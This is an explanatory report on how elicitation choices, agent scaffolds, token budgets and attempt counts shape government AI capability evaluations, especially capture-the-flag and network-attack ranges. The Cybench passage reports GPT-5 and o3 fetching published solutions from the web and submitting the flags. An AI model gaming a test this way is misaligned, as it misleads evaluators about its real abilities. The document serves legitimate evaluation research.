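# How elicitation effort and agent scaffolds affect comparisons between government AI evaluations

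## What a government test of an AI agent consists of

Since 2023 several governments have set up institutes that test advanced AI systems, chiefly to learn whether a system could help someone break into computer networks or make a biological or chemical weapon. Much of this testing now concerns AI agents. An agent is a language model with access to tools, such as a command line or a web browser, which works in a loop: it acts, reads the result and acts again until it finishes the job or runs out of resources. An agent's score depends on both the model and the tester, who writes the instructions, picks the tools and decides how long the agent may keep trying. Such work, done after a model's training to draw out what it can do, is called elicitation. Two institutes that put different amounts of effort into elicitation can publish different scores for the same model, even if neither has made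 a mistake.

### The institutes

The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) first evaluated frontier systems, the most capable of their day, in November 2023, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. The institute was called the AI Safety Institute until 14 February 2025.

Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of the standards agency NIST and began as the US AI Safety Institute. By October 2026 it had been renamed again, and Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) calls it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. Older test results carry the name CAISI. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) puts the centre's budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's, and reports that it has stopped publishing its research. The budget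 matters because elicitation takes staff time and computing power.

Singapore also has an AI Safety Institute. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises one of the Singapore institute's contributions to joint work, an essay on how to test a whole AI system, rather than the model alone, in conditions close to real use. The AI Office, a department of the European Commission, is responsible for testing in the European Union. It also oversees the EU's rules for general-purpose models, so it approaches testing partly as a regulator.

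All four belong to what is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (the Network). It started in San Francisco on 21 November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, and its 2024 mission statement lists ten founding members: Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. The membership has stayed the same. The name changed in December 2025, around the time of a meeting that CAISI hosted in San Diego. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* presents the change as a new focus on the science of measurement, with Britain as coordinator.

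### One task, from prompt to score

Agent evaluations, as CAISI defines them, test whether a model can use tools over many turns, with feedback, to solve problems such as debugging software or finding security holes. UK AISI relies heavily on capture-the-flag tasks, which are security exercises where the agent must find a text string, the flag, hidden in a computer system. Its *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* gives two reasons for using them. The format suits many skills and levels of difficulty, and a program can score the result because the agent either finds the flag or doesn't.

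In an invented example of such a task, a small shop's website runs on a test machine. A file on that machine contains the line FLAG{heron-41}, and the site's search box has a flaw that could let an attacker read the file.

The tester begins by giving the model a written prompt, which might contain only the site's address and an instruction to find the flag. A longer prompt might also describe what a flag looks like, advise the model to split the problem into parts, or explain that the exercise is legitimate so that the model does not refuse a request that looks criminal. But when the concern is inexperienced attackers, UK AISI wants prompts that reflect their limited knowledge, and suggests taking them directly from recorded conversations between such users and AI systems.

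The scaffold is the software around a model that makes it an agent. A language model on its own only turns text into more text. The scaffold sends the model the prompt and a list of available tools, checks the reply for a tool call (a request, in a fixed format, to run a command), passes the call on, and manages what the model reads next. UK AISI also counts error handling, which helps the model recover from problems, as part of the scaffold. Testers can use a simple scaffold that someone else wrote, build one for the test, or use a more elaborate design in which several copies of the model criticise one another's work.

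In its first reply, the model in the example might reason briefly about where shop websites tend to be weak and end with a call to fetch the front page. The tester has already influenced this reply through two kinds of setting, sampling settings and reasoning effort. Sampling settings govern how the model picks each next piece of text. The best known is temperature, which controls how predictable or varied the output is. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, notes that even a temperature of zero does not make runs identical, for reasons such as the way providers process requests in batches. Reasoning effort sets how much the model works through a problem in text before it answers. Higher effort generally improves performance and costs more, and the size of the gain depends on the field.

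The scaffold now runs the command in a sandbox, an isolated environment from which the agent cannot affect other computers, and returns the result, here the text of the front page. If its tools include a command line and a programming language, the model can then write and run its own attack programs. NIST points out that this flexibility also allows unintended ways of solving a task, and internet access allows more. When CAISI searched its old transcripts for the 40 tasks of Cybench, a public set of capture-the-flag exercises, it found three instances in which OpenAI's GPT-5 had solved a task with an answer from the web. In one, the model fetched a published solution and submitted the flag it contained. OpenAI's o3 had done something similar once, and nine other models never had. A scorer that only compares strings would accept such a flag. Cutting off the internet prevents this kind of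 cheating but also removes a resource that a real attacker would have.

The scaffold adds the front page to the record of the run, the model reads the longer record and replies again, and the loop repeats. After some rounds the model types malformed text into the search box, gets an error message that reveals the flaw, and writes a short program to read the file. Every round uses tokens, the word fragments developers use to measure the length of text. The tester sets a token budget, which limits how much text the model may read and write in one attempt. The AI Security Institute has shown that raising such limits changes the capability it measures. Models also have a context limit, the longest text they can take in at once. When a run approaches that limit, some scaffolds replace earlier steps with a summary, a method called compaction, so that the agent can continue.

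The model finally submits FLAG{heron-41}, and a program compares this submission with the correct string. The scoring rule also determines whether the attempt ends at the first wrong answer or the model can submit several, and whether it gets partial credit for milestones, such as finding the flaw without managing to exploit it. UK AISI considers partial credit useful when tasks are too hard for current models, because scores of zero don't show how close a model came.

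Chance also affects results, so testers repeat tasks. An attempt is one independent run from a fresh start, which institutes also call an epoch, trial, sample or trajectory. Suppose the agent finds the flag in four attempts out of ten. The tester can report an average success rate of 40%, or count the task as solved because at least one attempt succeeded. The second method is a form of pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds.

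### A model under a protocol

These choices, from the wording of the prompt to the scoring rule, make up the protocol. A score, S(m, p), depends on both the model m and the protocol p, so no test can score a model independently of a protocol. Similarly, a boiling point is incomplete without the pressure, since water boils at 100 °C at sea level and at a lower temperature on a mountain.

The model, m in the formula, can also vary. Several companies may run the same model on their own computers, some with a shorter context limit or with the model's numbers rounded to save memory, and the Network warns that its capabilities can differ materially between providers. Safeguards also affect scores, because a model that refuses to attack the shop's website scores zero on the task, however skilled it is. UK AISI therefore asks developers for a "helpful only" version of a model alongside the one they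 plan to release, for the ability to switch safeguards off, and for access to fine-tuning, which is additional training on a particular kind of task.

The Network advises recording the model version, the provider, the exact version of the test code and every relevant setting, since otherwise nobody may be able to interpret or reproduce the results later. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models requires evaluations to demonstrate reproducibility.

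The AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* cites research in which elicitation improved performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model. The techniques it covers are mostly familiar from the example: better prompts, more tools, a scaffold that guides the model's work, and generating several answers and choosing the best. The five- to twentyfold range is wide and does not translate into percentage points on any particular test, but it suggests that a difference in elicitation between two testers can matter as much as a substantial difference between two models.

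UK AISI links elicitation to the upper limit of a model's abilities, while the Network's definition asks for capability at a level relevant to what the test is meant to measure, which need not be the maximum. NIST's guidance calls the same activity performance optimisation. Under any of these definitions, a tester can underelicit, which means testing a model in a way that leaves some of its abilities out of the score. A tester can also overestimate the model by repeatedly adjusting the prompt on the tasks that will produce the final score, since the prompt may end up fitting those tasks and little else. UK AISI guards against this by using separate sets of tasks for elicitation and for the test.

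### Equal conditions or best performance

Some tests are meant to compare models, for example, to find out whether a new model is better than last year's or whether foreign models have caught up with domestic ones. The natural method is to give each model the same prompt, tools and budget. Other tests are meant to find the most that each model can do, which requires adapting the prompt, tools and budget to each model. These aims conflict when different models perform best with different setups.

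A hypothetical example has two models, 100 capture-the-flag tasks and two prompts. Prompt P requires the model to write a plan before every command, while Prompt Q states only the goal. Model A tends to lose track of the task without a plan. Model B plans well without being told to, so the required plans only use up part of its token budget.

| Tasks solved out of 100 (invented figures) | Prompt P | Prompt Q |
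|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60 | 40 |
| Model B | 45 | 65 |

With prompt P, model A solves 60 tasks and model B solves 45. With prompt Q, A solves 40 and B solves 65. Both comparisons test the models under equal conditions, but they rank them in opposite orders. If each model gets the prompt that suits it, B leads by 65 to 60. Giving both models only prompt P would therefore underelicit B, because the tester would report its ability as 45 tasks when it can solve at least 65.

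When a tester adapts the prompt to each model, the reported score is the largest S(m, p) among the protocols tried, and nobody can try them all. If tuning tasks are properly separated from test tasks, that score estimates a lower bound on what the model can do. A third prompt might have lifted A to 70. If the tester spent two weeks on B and an afternoon on A, the five-task gap may reflect only the difference in effort. When UK AISI built its baselines, the results from earlier systems that it compares new ones with, it named as a key question how much tailored elicitation each model should get in limited time. The choice affects both comparisons between systems and confidence about the limits of their capabilities. One compromise is to equalise the search instead of the prompt, for example by trying the same ten prompts on every model and keeping the best for each. That still favours whichever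 model the ten prompts happen to suit.

A single institute can have both aims. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the American centre is to evaluate capabilities that may endanger national security, and to assess the capabilities of American and adversary systems and the state of international competition. The first task requires measuring each model's best performance. For the second, the natural approach is to rank models tested under equal conditions, but ranking the best that each country's models can do would be just as legitimate and might produce a different order.

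The Network's 2026 guidance treats judging answers separately from generating them. Testers should always use the same criteria and the same graders for every model, so that a difference in scores reflects the answers. How uniform the generation should be, including prompts and inference settings such as reasoning effort, depends on what the tester wants to learn. To learn how a specific prompt performs across models, the tester must keep it fixed. But if the aim is to find out what a model is capable of, a prompt that works badly on that model gives little information about what it could do with a better one. The AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* records that Network members had agreed earlier in the year that a test may aim at best-case performance or at performance in expected real-world use, depending on its objective.

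This seems right, but it leaves the decision to each tester. Two institutes can both follow the guidance and still produce results that shouldn't be compared, because one held prompts fixed and the other tuned them. The guidance also excludes agent evaluations from its scope, though it says many of its practices apply to them. Generating answers and judging them are harder to separate in an agent evaluation than in a written exam. If the scorer replies "incorrect" to a wrong flag and lets the agent continue, that reply gives the model information that affects its next answer.

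### Why underelicitation worries governments

A government test that underestimates a model can leave the public exposed to a risk that officials believe they have ruled out, whereas a company that makes the same error in a product test loses some sales. UK AISI has been working towards capability thresholds, which are specific abilities that signal potentially severe risk and should trigger action. The test results that count as crossing a threshold would be set in advance. If a model fell short only because of a clumsy prompt, the test would not trigger that action.

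Once a model is public, attackers can go beyond a government test by writing better prompts, connecting new tools or training the model further. UK AISI lists the release of a new agent framework by a third party as a reason to retest an old model. Attackers also have more time than testers, because they can continue for as long as the model remains available. Of UK AISI's three tiers of testing, the lightest is automated and takes a few days, the middle one takes one to two weeks, and the most intensive can take several weeks. After its first year of testing, UK AISI conceded that it had "a long way to go" before it could claim to elicit anything near the ceiling that a well-motivated actor could reach.

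Tiered testing adds another risk, because an underelicited model can pass the light tier and never undergo the more thorough tests that would have found a dangerous ability. A surprising or worrying result in the light tier triggers those tests, yet UK AISI expects the light tier to have low accuracy and to give little confidence that it captures a model's most advanced capabilities. The institute treats the reliability of lower tiers as an open scientific question and lists false negatives, where a test misses a dangerous ability, as one way they might fail.

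The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* argues that developers' own safety research follows no common standard of quality, and that only states can run evaluations on national security questions because these need very sensitive knowledge. If a government institute underestimates a model on such a question, there may be no outside tester who knows enough to notice.

A government need not always push for the highest score it can get. UK AISI matches its elicitation to the attacker it is considering, since malicious actors differ in technical skill, knowledge of the field and the computing power they can buy. A result that takes specialists several weeks and a costly multi-agent scaffold is good evidence of what a hostile state could do with the model, but weaker evidence of what a lone amateur could do. A plain prompt and a small budget may give a more accurate result for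 the amateur, so the same model can have two correct scores on the same task, each for a different attacker.

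## Setting the token budget

Much of a token budget is spent on rereading, because the scaffold sends the model the whole record of the attempt before every step. Suppose each step adds 2,000 tokens of commands and output. After 60 steps the record is 120,000 tokens long, but the model has read 2,000 tokens, then 4,000, then 6,000 and so on, about 3.7 million in total. A budget of 2.5 million would have stopped it after 49 steps. According to *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026), a coding agent uses about 3,500 times as many tokens as a model answering a single reasoning question about code, mainly because the agent keeps rereading its growing record.

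Testers also measure budgets differently. Some limit only the tokens a model writes, and others limit steps, minutes or dollars. UK AISI's 2026 studies count every token the model reads or writes, including its reasoning, so comparing AISI's 50 million tokens with another tester's 50,000 output tokens requires a conversion.

### From attempts to a capability curve

A capability curve plots a model's score against its token budget. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (UK AISI, June 2026), McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues build the whole curve from one set of long attempts, without running a separate test at each budget. They give every attempt a large budget and record the token count at which it first succeeds. For any smaller budget, an attempt counts as a success only if it first succeeded within that budget.

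In symbols, let s_i be the final score of attempt i (1 or 0 on a pass/fail task) and κ_i the number of tokens it had used when it first reached that score. Its score at budget t is

S_i(t) = s_i if κ_i ≤ t, and 0 otherwise.

The curve y(t) is the average of S_i(t) over all attempts. It is the score S(m, p) from the previous section, with only the budget in the protocol p varying.

In a hypothetical test, an agent makes five attempts, each capped at 50 million tokens. Four succeed, after 0.8, 3, 9 and 22 million tokens, and the fifth fails. The score is 20% at a budget of 2.5 million, 40% at 5 million, 60% at 10 million and 80% at 50 million. The tester only has to run the attempts once, at the largest budget, to get the scores for all the smaller ones.

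This method assumes the agent behaves the same way whatever its budget. In a note on measures of ability, METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI agents, points out that a person who expects to work for a week starts differently from one who has a day. An agent that knows it has 50 million tokens may explore slowly at first, so its record at the 1-million mark would understate what it would have done with a budget of 1 million. METR says the size of this effect is unclear. The curve also can't fall, because an attempt keeps its credit even if the model later replaces a correct answer with a wrong one.

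If the curve is still rising at the cap, the final score is only a lower bound. McFadyen and colleagues measure the slope there by comparing the score at the cap with the score at half the cap:

g = (y(cap) − y(cap/2)) / log₁₀(2)

Dividing the gain from one doubling by log₁₀(2), about 0.301, converts it into a gain per tenfold increase in tokens. If a model scores 57% at 25 million tokens and 60% at 50 million, the slope is 3 / 0.301, or about 10 points per tenfold increase. The paper classifies growth as weak when the slope is below 1 point, and then treats the curve as having reached a plateau.

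Whether a model "plateaus" by that threshold can depend on one or two lucky attempts. In UK AISI's set of 71 capture-the-flag tasks, each model makes five attempts per task, or 355 in total. One success in the last doubling gives a slope of 0.94, just under the threshold, and two put the curve over it. The paper's mathematics test has only 12 tasks, so a single late success produces a slope of 5.5. The paper calls the threshold a descriptive convention.

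### Gains beyond the usual budgets

McFadyen and colleagues tested three generations of models from Anthropic (Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6) and three from OpenAI (GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4) on five benchmarks outside cybersecurity. Every model got the same prompts and the same scaffold, in which the model alternates between reasoning and tool calls. The researchers raised the budget to between 5 and 30 million tokens per attempt, applied compaction whenever the record passed 130,000 tokens, and let models submit more answers after their first. Each model made ten attempts at each task. In five, it learned whether its answers were right, and in the other five, only that they had been saved. The researchers deliberately kept these methods simple, so the results are a conservative estimate of what larger token budgets can do.

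The table shows the six models' average gain when the token budget rises from the upper end of the usual published range to the new cap. The last column, which is not in the paper, divides that gain by the number of doublings between the two budgets.

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | New cap | Gain in points | Points per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions from many fields) | 64,000 | 5 million | +11.9 ± 10.4 | 1.9 |
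| FrontierMath (expert-level mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | +11.7 ± 11.0 | 3.5 |
| TerminalBench (jobs on a command line) | 7.3 million | 10 million | +1.3 ± 1.0 | 2.8 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | +0.3 ± 0.4 | 0.03 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (changes to existing software) | 16 million | 30 million | +0.3 ± 0.3 | 0.3 |

On Humanity's Last Exam and FrontierMath, the uncertainty is almost as large as the gain, so the average is a poor guide to what any one model would gain. FrontierMath's figure is also based on those 12 tasks, some of which may have been in newer models' training data. The models had no tools on Humanity's Last Exam, so they could use extra tokens only to think more and give more answers. They gained 15.5 ± 12.3 points when they were told whether they were right, and 8.3 ± 7.5 points when they weren't.

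The three small gains in the table differ in how strongly they suggest that extra tokens don't help. TerminalBench scores rose only 1.3 points, but the budget grew by less than half a doubling. They rose more per doubling than scores on Humanity's Last Exam, and all six models' curves were still rising at 10 million tokens. HealthBench scores stayed flat over more than nine doublings, which is much stronger evidence that extra tokens don't help there. The evidence from SWE-Bench Pro is between these two in strength, with almost no gain over slightly less than one doubling.

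A flat curve can also come from a stopping rule. McFadyen and colleagues ended an attempt when a second model judged that the agent had submitted essentially the same answer three times in a row. When agents got no feedback on correctness, that rule ended between 92% and 100% of attempts on FrontierMath, HealthBench and SWE-Bench Pro. Most of those attempts ended far below the token cap, so raising it would have changed little. On TerminalBench, 34% of attempts without feedback used up all their tokens. If testers publish how attempts ended, readers can check whether the budget limited the model.

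UK AISI's July blog post on this work, *More compute, more capability*, reports a much larger gain for software than the paper does. Performance on TerminalBench and SWE-Bench Pro rose by about 25% when the budget went from 1 million to 10 million tokens. The two results are compatible because most of the gain on these benchmarks comes at lower budgets, and the paper's comparison starts higher. On SWE-Bench Pro, the blog post's range ends at 10 million tokens and the paper's begins at 16 million. On TerminalBench, the two ranges overlap only between 7.3 and 10 million.

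Either starting point is defensible, since testers' usual budgets vary so much. Published TerminalBench runs have time limits of 10 minutes to 3.3 hours per task, and SWE-Bench Pro runs have limits of 50 to 250 turns. McFadyen and colleagues converted these limits to tokens by checking how many their own agents had used by the time each limit would have stopped them. The results were roughly 0.9 to 7.3 million tokens for TerminalBench and 0.5 to 16 million for SWE-Bench Pro. They also checked 61 published sources of benchmark results and found that 42 (69%) disclosed no token budget, so readers can't tell whether those scores come from the steep or flat part of the curve.

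### Why security tests need large budgets

UK AISI first found in cybersecurity testing that its token budgets were too small. In March 2026 it published *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a study with the security company Irregular. Each organisation ran some of its private tasks with unusually high limits. UK AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns. The models solved about 8% of UK AISI's tasks only after using more than 10 million tokens, so a tester who stopped at 10 million would have recorded those tasks as too hard for them.

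Older models often got stuck early because they lost track of what they had done or couldn't recover from a mistake, and with extra tokens they mostly kept doing the same things. Models from November 2025 onwards could make good use of 10 to 50 times the typical budget. The study's two testers ran only security tasks, couldn't separate the scaffold's contribution from the model's, and made too few attempts to estimate success rates precisely.

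UK AISI's success rates rose by about the same number of points each time the budget doubled. When that holds, the curve is a straight line on a logarithmic scale, and anyone who knows two points on it can estimate the score in between. The institute's illustration is a model that scores 5% at 2 million tokens and might reach 30% at 50 million. Going from 2 to 50 million multiplies the budget by 25, which is log₂(25) ≈ 4.64 doublings. The 25-point gain therefore comes to about 5.4 points per doubling. A budget of 10 million is 2.32 doublings above 2 million, so the model would score about

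5 + 2.32 × 5.4 ≈ 17.5%.

Three institutes with budgets of 2, 10 and 50 million tokens would then report 5%, 17.5% and 30% for the same model, tasks and prompts. If a government had set its threshold for action at 20%, only the result from the 50-million-token budget would reach it.

The line is straight because a suite contains tasks of very different lengths. In *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling*, Jorgensen, Mitchell and colleagues looked at tasks one by one and found that the number of tokens a model needs for a given task varies fairly little on a logarithmic scale. The model's chance of solving that task is close to zero below a certain budget and then climbs steeply. If the budgets at which tasks become solvable are spread evenly over the logarithmic scale, each doubling makes a similar number of additional tasks solvable, and the average rises smoothly. Redwood Research's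 *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* similarly distinguishes using more compute on the same task from using more because the task is larger. If Jorgensen and colleagues are right, much of a rising curve would come from larger tasks.

UK AISI found that tasks that take a skilled person longer also tend to need more tokens. It compared the human time with the fewest tokens used in any successful attempt, for each of 78 of its own security tasks and 211 of METR's software tasks. Doubling the human time multiplied the tokens needed by between 1.6 and 2. Individual tasks varied widely around this trend, and the institute has tested it only in these two fields. But the trend means that a fixed budget cuts off the longest tasks first, and these are likely to include the ones that matter most for security.

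The clearest case is The Last Ones, a cyber range that UK AISI built to simulate an attack on a company's network. The attack has 32 linked steps, from exploring the network to taking it over, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete them (an earlier estimate was 14). Folkerts, Payne and colleagues tested seven models on it in *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* (2026). With a budget of 10 million tokens, the average number of completed steps rose from 1.7 for GPT-4o, released in August 2024, to 9.8 for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. Raising the budget to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59%. They saw no plateau, and their best attempt reached step 22.

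They also noted that an attacker needs no technical sophistication to get this gain. That complicates matching elicitation to the attacker, because even an amateur can pay for a large token budget. A test meant to represent amateurs might use a plain prompt, but there is less reason to limit it to a small budget.

No model completed The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million tokens. In April 2026, UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that the Anthropic model was the first to finish the range, in 3 of 10 attempts with a budget of 100 million tokens. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. A later version finished in 6 of 10 attempts with the same budget, so the improvement came from the newer version or, with only ten attempts each, partly from chance. A tester who capped attempts at 10 million tokens would have reported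 no complete attacks by either version.

It is less clear whether 100 million tokens are enough. In April, UK AISI found that Mythos Preview was still making progress at the cap. McFadyen and colleagues concluded from data on the later version that it had plateaued at a high but incomplete average. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the oldest model in their comparison, also plateaued, but probably because it was stuck at a low level. A plateau therefore shows only that more tokens no longer change the result under that protocol, not whether the model is good at the task. The evidence is also thinner at higher token budgets because, for three of the models in the April evaluation, 15 attempts went up to 10 million tokens and only 5 up to 100 million.

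UK AISI now has a harder range than The Last Ones. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, which the institute published on 1 December 2026, describes a network with stronger defences and no deliberately planted way in. With their safeguards against cyber misuse switched off, both OpenAI models in the title solved the range in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

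### Time horizons and the 2.5-million-token cap

A time horizon summarizes a model's results on a suite of tasks as a single length of time. Testers estimate how long each task takes a human expert, fit an S-shaped curve to the model's success rate as tasks get longer, and find the task length at which that rate falls to a chosen level. UK AISI uses 80%. An 80% horizon of two hours means the model should succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take an expert two hours, provided they resemble the tasks in the suite.

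Time horizons rise with the token budget. *More compute, more capability* estimates the horizon of the best models at roughly 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens per task and roughly 14 hours with 50 million. For one recent model, the same increase in budget raised the horizon from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours.

The 14-hour figure is rougher than the 2-hour one. In May 2026 the longest task in the suite took 12 hours, so a 14-hour horizon is probably longer than any task the models attempted. Only six tasks took eight hours or more, and UK AISI had few human timings for those. It timed experts on just over a third of the whole suite and relied on estimates for the rest.

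UK AISI knows that 2.5 million tokens is too few to show what current models can do. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May, says the institute keeps this cap so that its results stay comparable over time, and because a horizon can only be calculated if the model fails often enough for the fitted curve to fall below 80% success. Even with the cap, Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest tasks every time. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved five of them every time, and also solved the sixth every time when the institute lifted the cap.

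Keeping the cap fixed at 2.5 million tokens makes old and new results comparable, but only as measures of what models can do with that many tokens. The cap understates newer models' abilities more, because they gain more from extra tokens. At this cap, UK AISI had estimated that horizons doubled every 4.7 months from late 2024. For models from the past year, it found that the trend was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million, so the horizon doubled in about five-eighths of the time. A government that tracked only the results at 2.5 million tokens would expect dangerous abilities later than one that tracked the results at 50 million.

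Capability curves offer a partial solution. An institute can run new models at 50 million tokens and use the same attempts both to start a new series and to continue the old one, counting any success after 2.5 million tokens as a failure in the old series. But to include older models in the new series, it would have to run them again at the higher budget. McFadyen and colleagues recommend comparing generations at matched budgets over a wide shared range, which requires those reruns.

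### Choosing where to stop

Irregular has proposed using cost per success to help choose budgets. This is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. At a very small budget almost nothing succeeds, so each success is expensive. The figure falls as the budget grows, then rises again when most of the extra money goes to agents that have already made a fatal mistake or can't solve the task. UK AISI and Irregular found this dip in their data on difficult tasks, and suggest using the low point to avoid overspending.

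An invented example shows how to find the dip and what it can miss. An agent makes ten attempts at a hard task, and tokens cost $0.20 per million. Five attempts succeed, after 4, 6, 8, 9 and 30 million tokens, and the other five never do. Each attempt stops when it succeeds or its budget runs out.

| Budget per attempt | Successes | Tokens used by all ten attempts | Total cost | Cost per success |
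|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 1 | 49 million | $9.80 | $9.80 |
| 10 million | 4 | 87 million | $17.40 | $4.35 |
| 30 million | 5 | 207 million | $41.40 | $8.28 |
| 50 million | 5 | 307 million | $61.40 | $12.28 |

Cost per success is lowest at 10 million tokens, where the model succeeds 40% of the time. At 30 million, it succeeds 50% of the time. The extra success costs another $24, which an attacker would gladly pay if the break-in were worth thousands. Cost per success is a good measure of how cheaply someone could use a model for an attack. But an institute that wants to know the most a model can do will set too small a budget if it minimizes cost per success and some successes come late in the run.

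An alternative is to raise the budget until the score stops rising. METR observes that this is common practice but gives no answer when the score never stops rising. UK AISI is working on what it calls "minimum informative budgets", which it wants to define by checking whether more compute has stopped expanding a model's reach, meaning the set of tasks it can solve at all. McFadyen and colleagues count a task as within reach if at least two attempts solve it, which excludes most lucky successes.

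If the institute had counted only complete attacks on The Last Ones, checking reach would have been misleading. Reach would have been zero at both 10 million and 20 million tokens, which looks like a plateau, but complete attacks begin at 30 million. Counting completed steps would have shown that the agents were still advancing. A minimum informative budget for long tasks is therefore safer when the scoring gives partial credit.

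Any such budget will also go out of date. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models in the UK AISI paper plateaued early, while the later ones generally kept improving at larger budgets. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, an analysis from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, finds a plateau in every period of model releases it examines, but the largest useful budget grows from one period to the next. A budget that was large enough for last year's models may therefore stop newer ones while they are still improving, and two institutes that tested different generations at the same budget may have elicited one far better than the other.

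Single attempts are still fairly cheap. With UK AISI's limit of 50 million tokens, an attempt cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. Irregular paid from under $1 for easy tasks to nearly $100 for a few of the hardest. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) puts the quickest solution of Zero Energy at 5 hours 18 minutes and an estimated $50, though an error in the setup gave the model a head start. Evaluations become expensive because they require many attempts. Jorgensen and colleagues describe one with 107 tasks and five attempts at each, which at $10 per attempt would cost a little over $5,000 for one model. Trying ten prompts at full length would raise that to more than $50,000. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* reports $40,000 for 21,730 agent runs across nine models and nine benchmarks, or less than $2 per run, with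 costs that varied by four orders of magnitude between benchmark runs.

Testers can save some of this money by making fewer attempts. In *Optimal stopping*, UK AISI presents a program that stops repeating a task once the estimated success rate is precise enough or no longer changes. In trials, it cut the number of planned runs by 57% to 97% without affecting the scores. The trials used public benchmarks, such as mathematics and science questions, so the savings on long agent tasks may differ. The program requires more data when the estimated success rate is below 1%, because one rare success may be the most important result on a test for dangerous abilities.

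Predicting the results of large-budget runs from small-budget ones would save more. Jorgensen and colleagues found that 20 runs cut off at 1 million tokens were enough to tell successive generations of models apart. But they also found it hard to predict which new tasks a new model would solve, which is often the purpose of a safety test. Extending the curve beyond the tested range is also risky because gains can shrink at larger budgets. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) follows four agent systems from 100,000 to 100 million tokens. They kept improving, but the gain from each tenfold increase shrank at the largest budgets. In UK AISI's illustration, a straight line would predict about 35% at 100 million tokens, but the true figure would be lower if the curve bends as it did for those agents.

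### Tasks that don't respond to more tokens

Some evidence, including from HealthBench, suggests that extra tokens rarely help, which would make large budgets wasteful. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* finds that higher token use doesn't lead to higher success rates on coding tasks. In *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), success on the Cybench security tasks rises with spending, but on a test of defensive security work, the best model, Claude Opus 4.8, used only about a tenth as many tokens as DeepSeek's models. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) reports that in the Network's third joint exercise, a much larger budget made almost no difference to one model's results on Cybench. UK AISI and Irregular themselves cite METR results suggesting that performance on some software tasks stops improving at high budgets.

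To learn whether a token budget is too low, a tester has to vary it for the same model on the same tasks, as the joint exercise and UK AISI did. Part of the evidence above instead compares token use between successful and failed attempts, or between strong and weak models, which doesn't show whether a higher budget would help. A stuck agent keeps using tokens until something stops it, while one that finds the solution quickly stops early, so attempts that use many tokens will often be failures even if a higher cap would let some of them succeed. Likewise, a strong model can beat a weak one with fewer tokens and still do better with more.

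Those comparisons do show that the effect of a larger token budget depends on the task and the model. UK AISI's explanation is that extra tokens help most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running a program or trying out an exploit, and help little when feedback is weak or missing. That would account for the steep curves on security tasks and the flat one on HealthBench, where the model has no tools and nothing to test its advice against. McFadyen and colleagues are more cautious about HealthBench. They say the models may have lacked the medical knowledge, but the automated grader or the scaffold may also have held the scores down. In their experiment, letting a model submit further answers improved its HealthBench results by about 14 points, even though raising the token budget had barely changed them.

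## Choosing the number of attempts and what counts as success

Besides setting a token budget for each attempt, the tester has to decide how many attempts the agent gets at each task and how to turn the outcomes into a score. Suppose a report says that an agent had "ten tries" at the shop's website from the earlier example. The tester may have run the task ten times from a fresh start and averaged the outcomes, which makes the score more precise without changing it on average. Or the tester may have counted the task as solved if any of the ten attempts found the flag, in which case the expected score rises with every added attempt. Or the agent may have had a single attempt in which it could submit ten flags and keep working after each wrong one. This also tends to raise the score, but the tries aren't independent, because the model can still see its earlier answers.

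Testing software makes these options easy to confuse. UK AISI maintains Inspect, an open-source program for running evaluations. According to UK AISI's *ReAct Agent*, the documentation for Inspect's standard agent, the "attempts" setting controls how many answers the agent may submit within one run, and its default is one. A separate setting, "epochs", controls the number of independent runs. Inspect Evals' *Catastrophic Cyber Capabilities Benchmark (3CB)* describes a set of hacking tasks whose creators count a task as solved if any of ten runs succeeds. A tester who changes the number of epochs without specifying that rule gets the average instead. Until May 2026, the code for these tasks also used each task's turn limit as the value for "attempts", so the limit on how long the agent could work also set how many answers it could submit.

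Readers often can't tell which option a tester chose. Of the 61 published sources that McFadyen and colleagues checked, 34 didn't disclose the number of independent attempts per task, and 28 didn't disclose the number of submissions per attempt.

### Mean success rate and pass@k

If a model succeeds in c of n attempts at a task, its mean success rate on that task is c/n. The standard estimate of pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds, is

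pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the chance that k attempts, drawn at random from the n, all turn out to be failures. For a whole suite, the tester averages either figure over the tasks.

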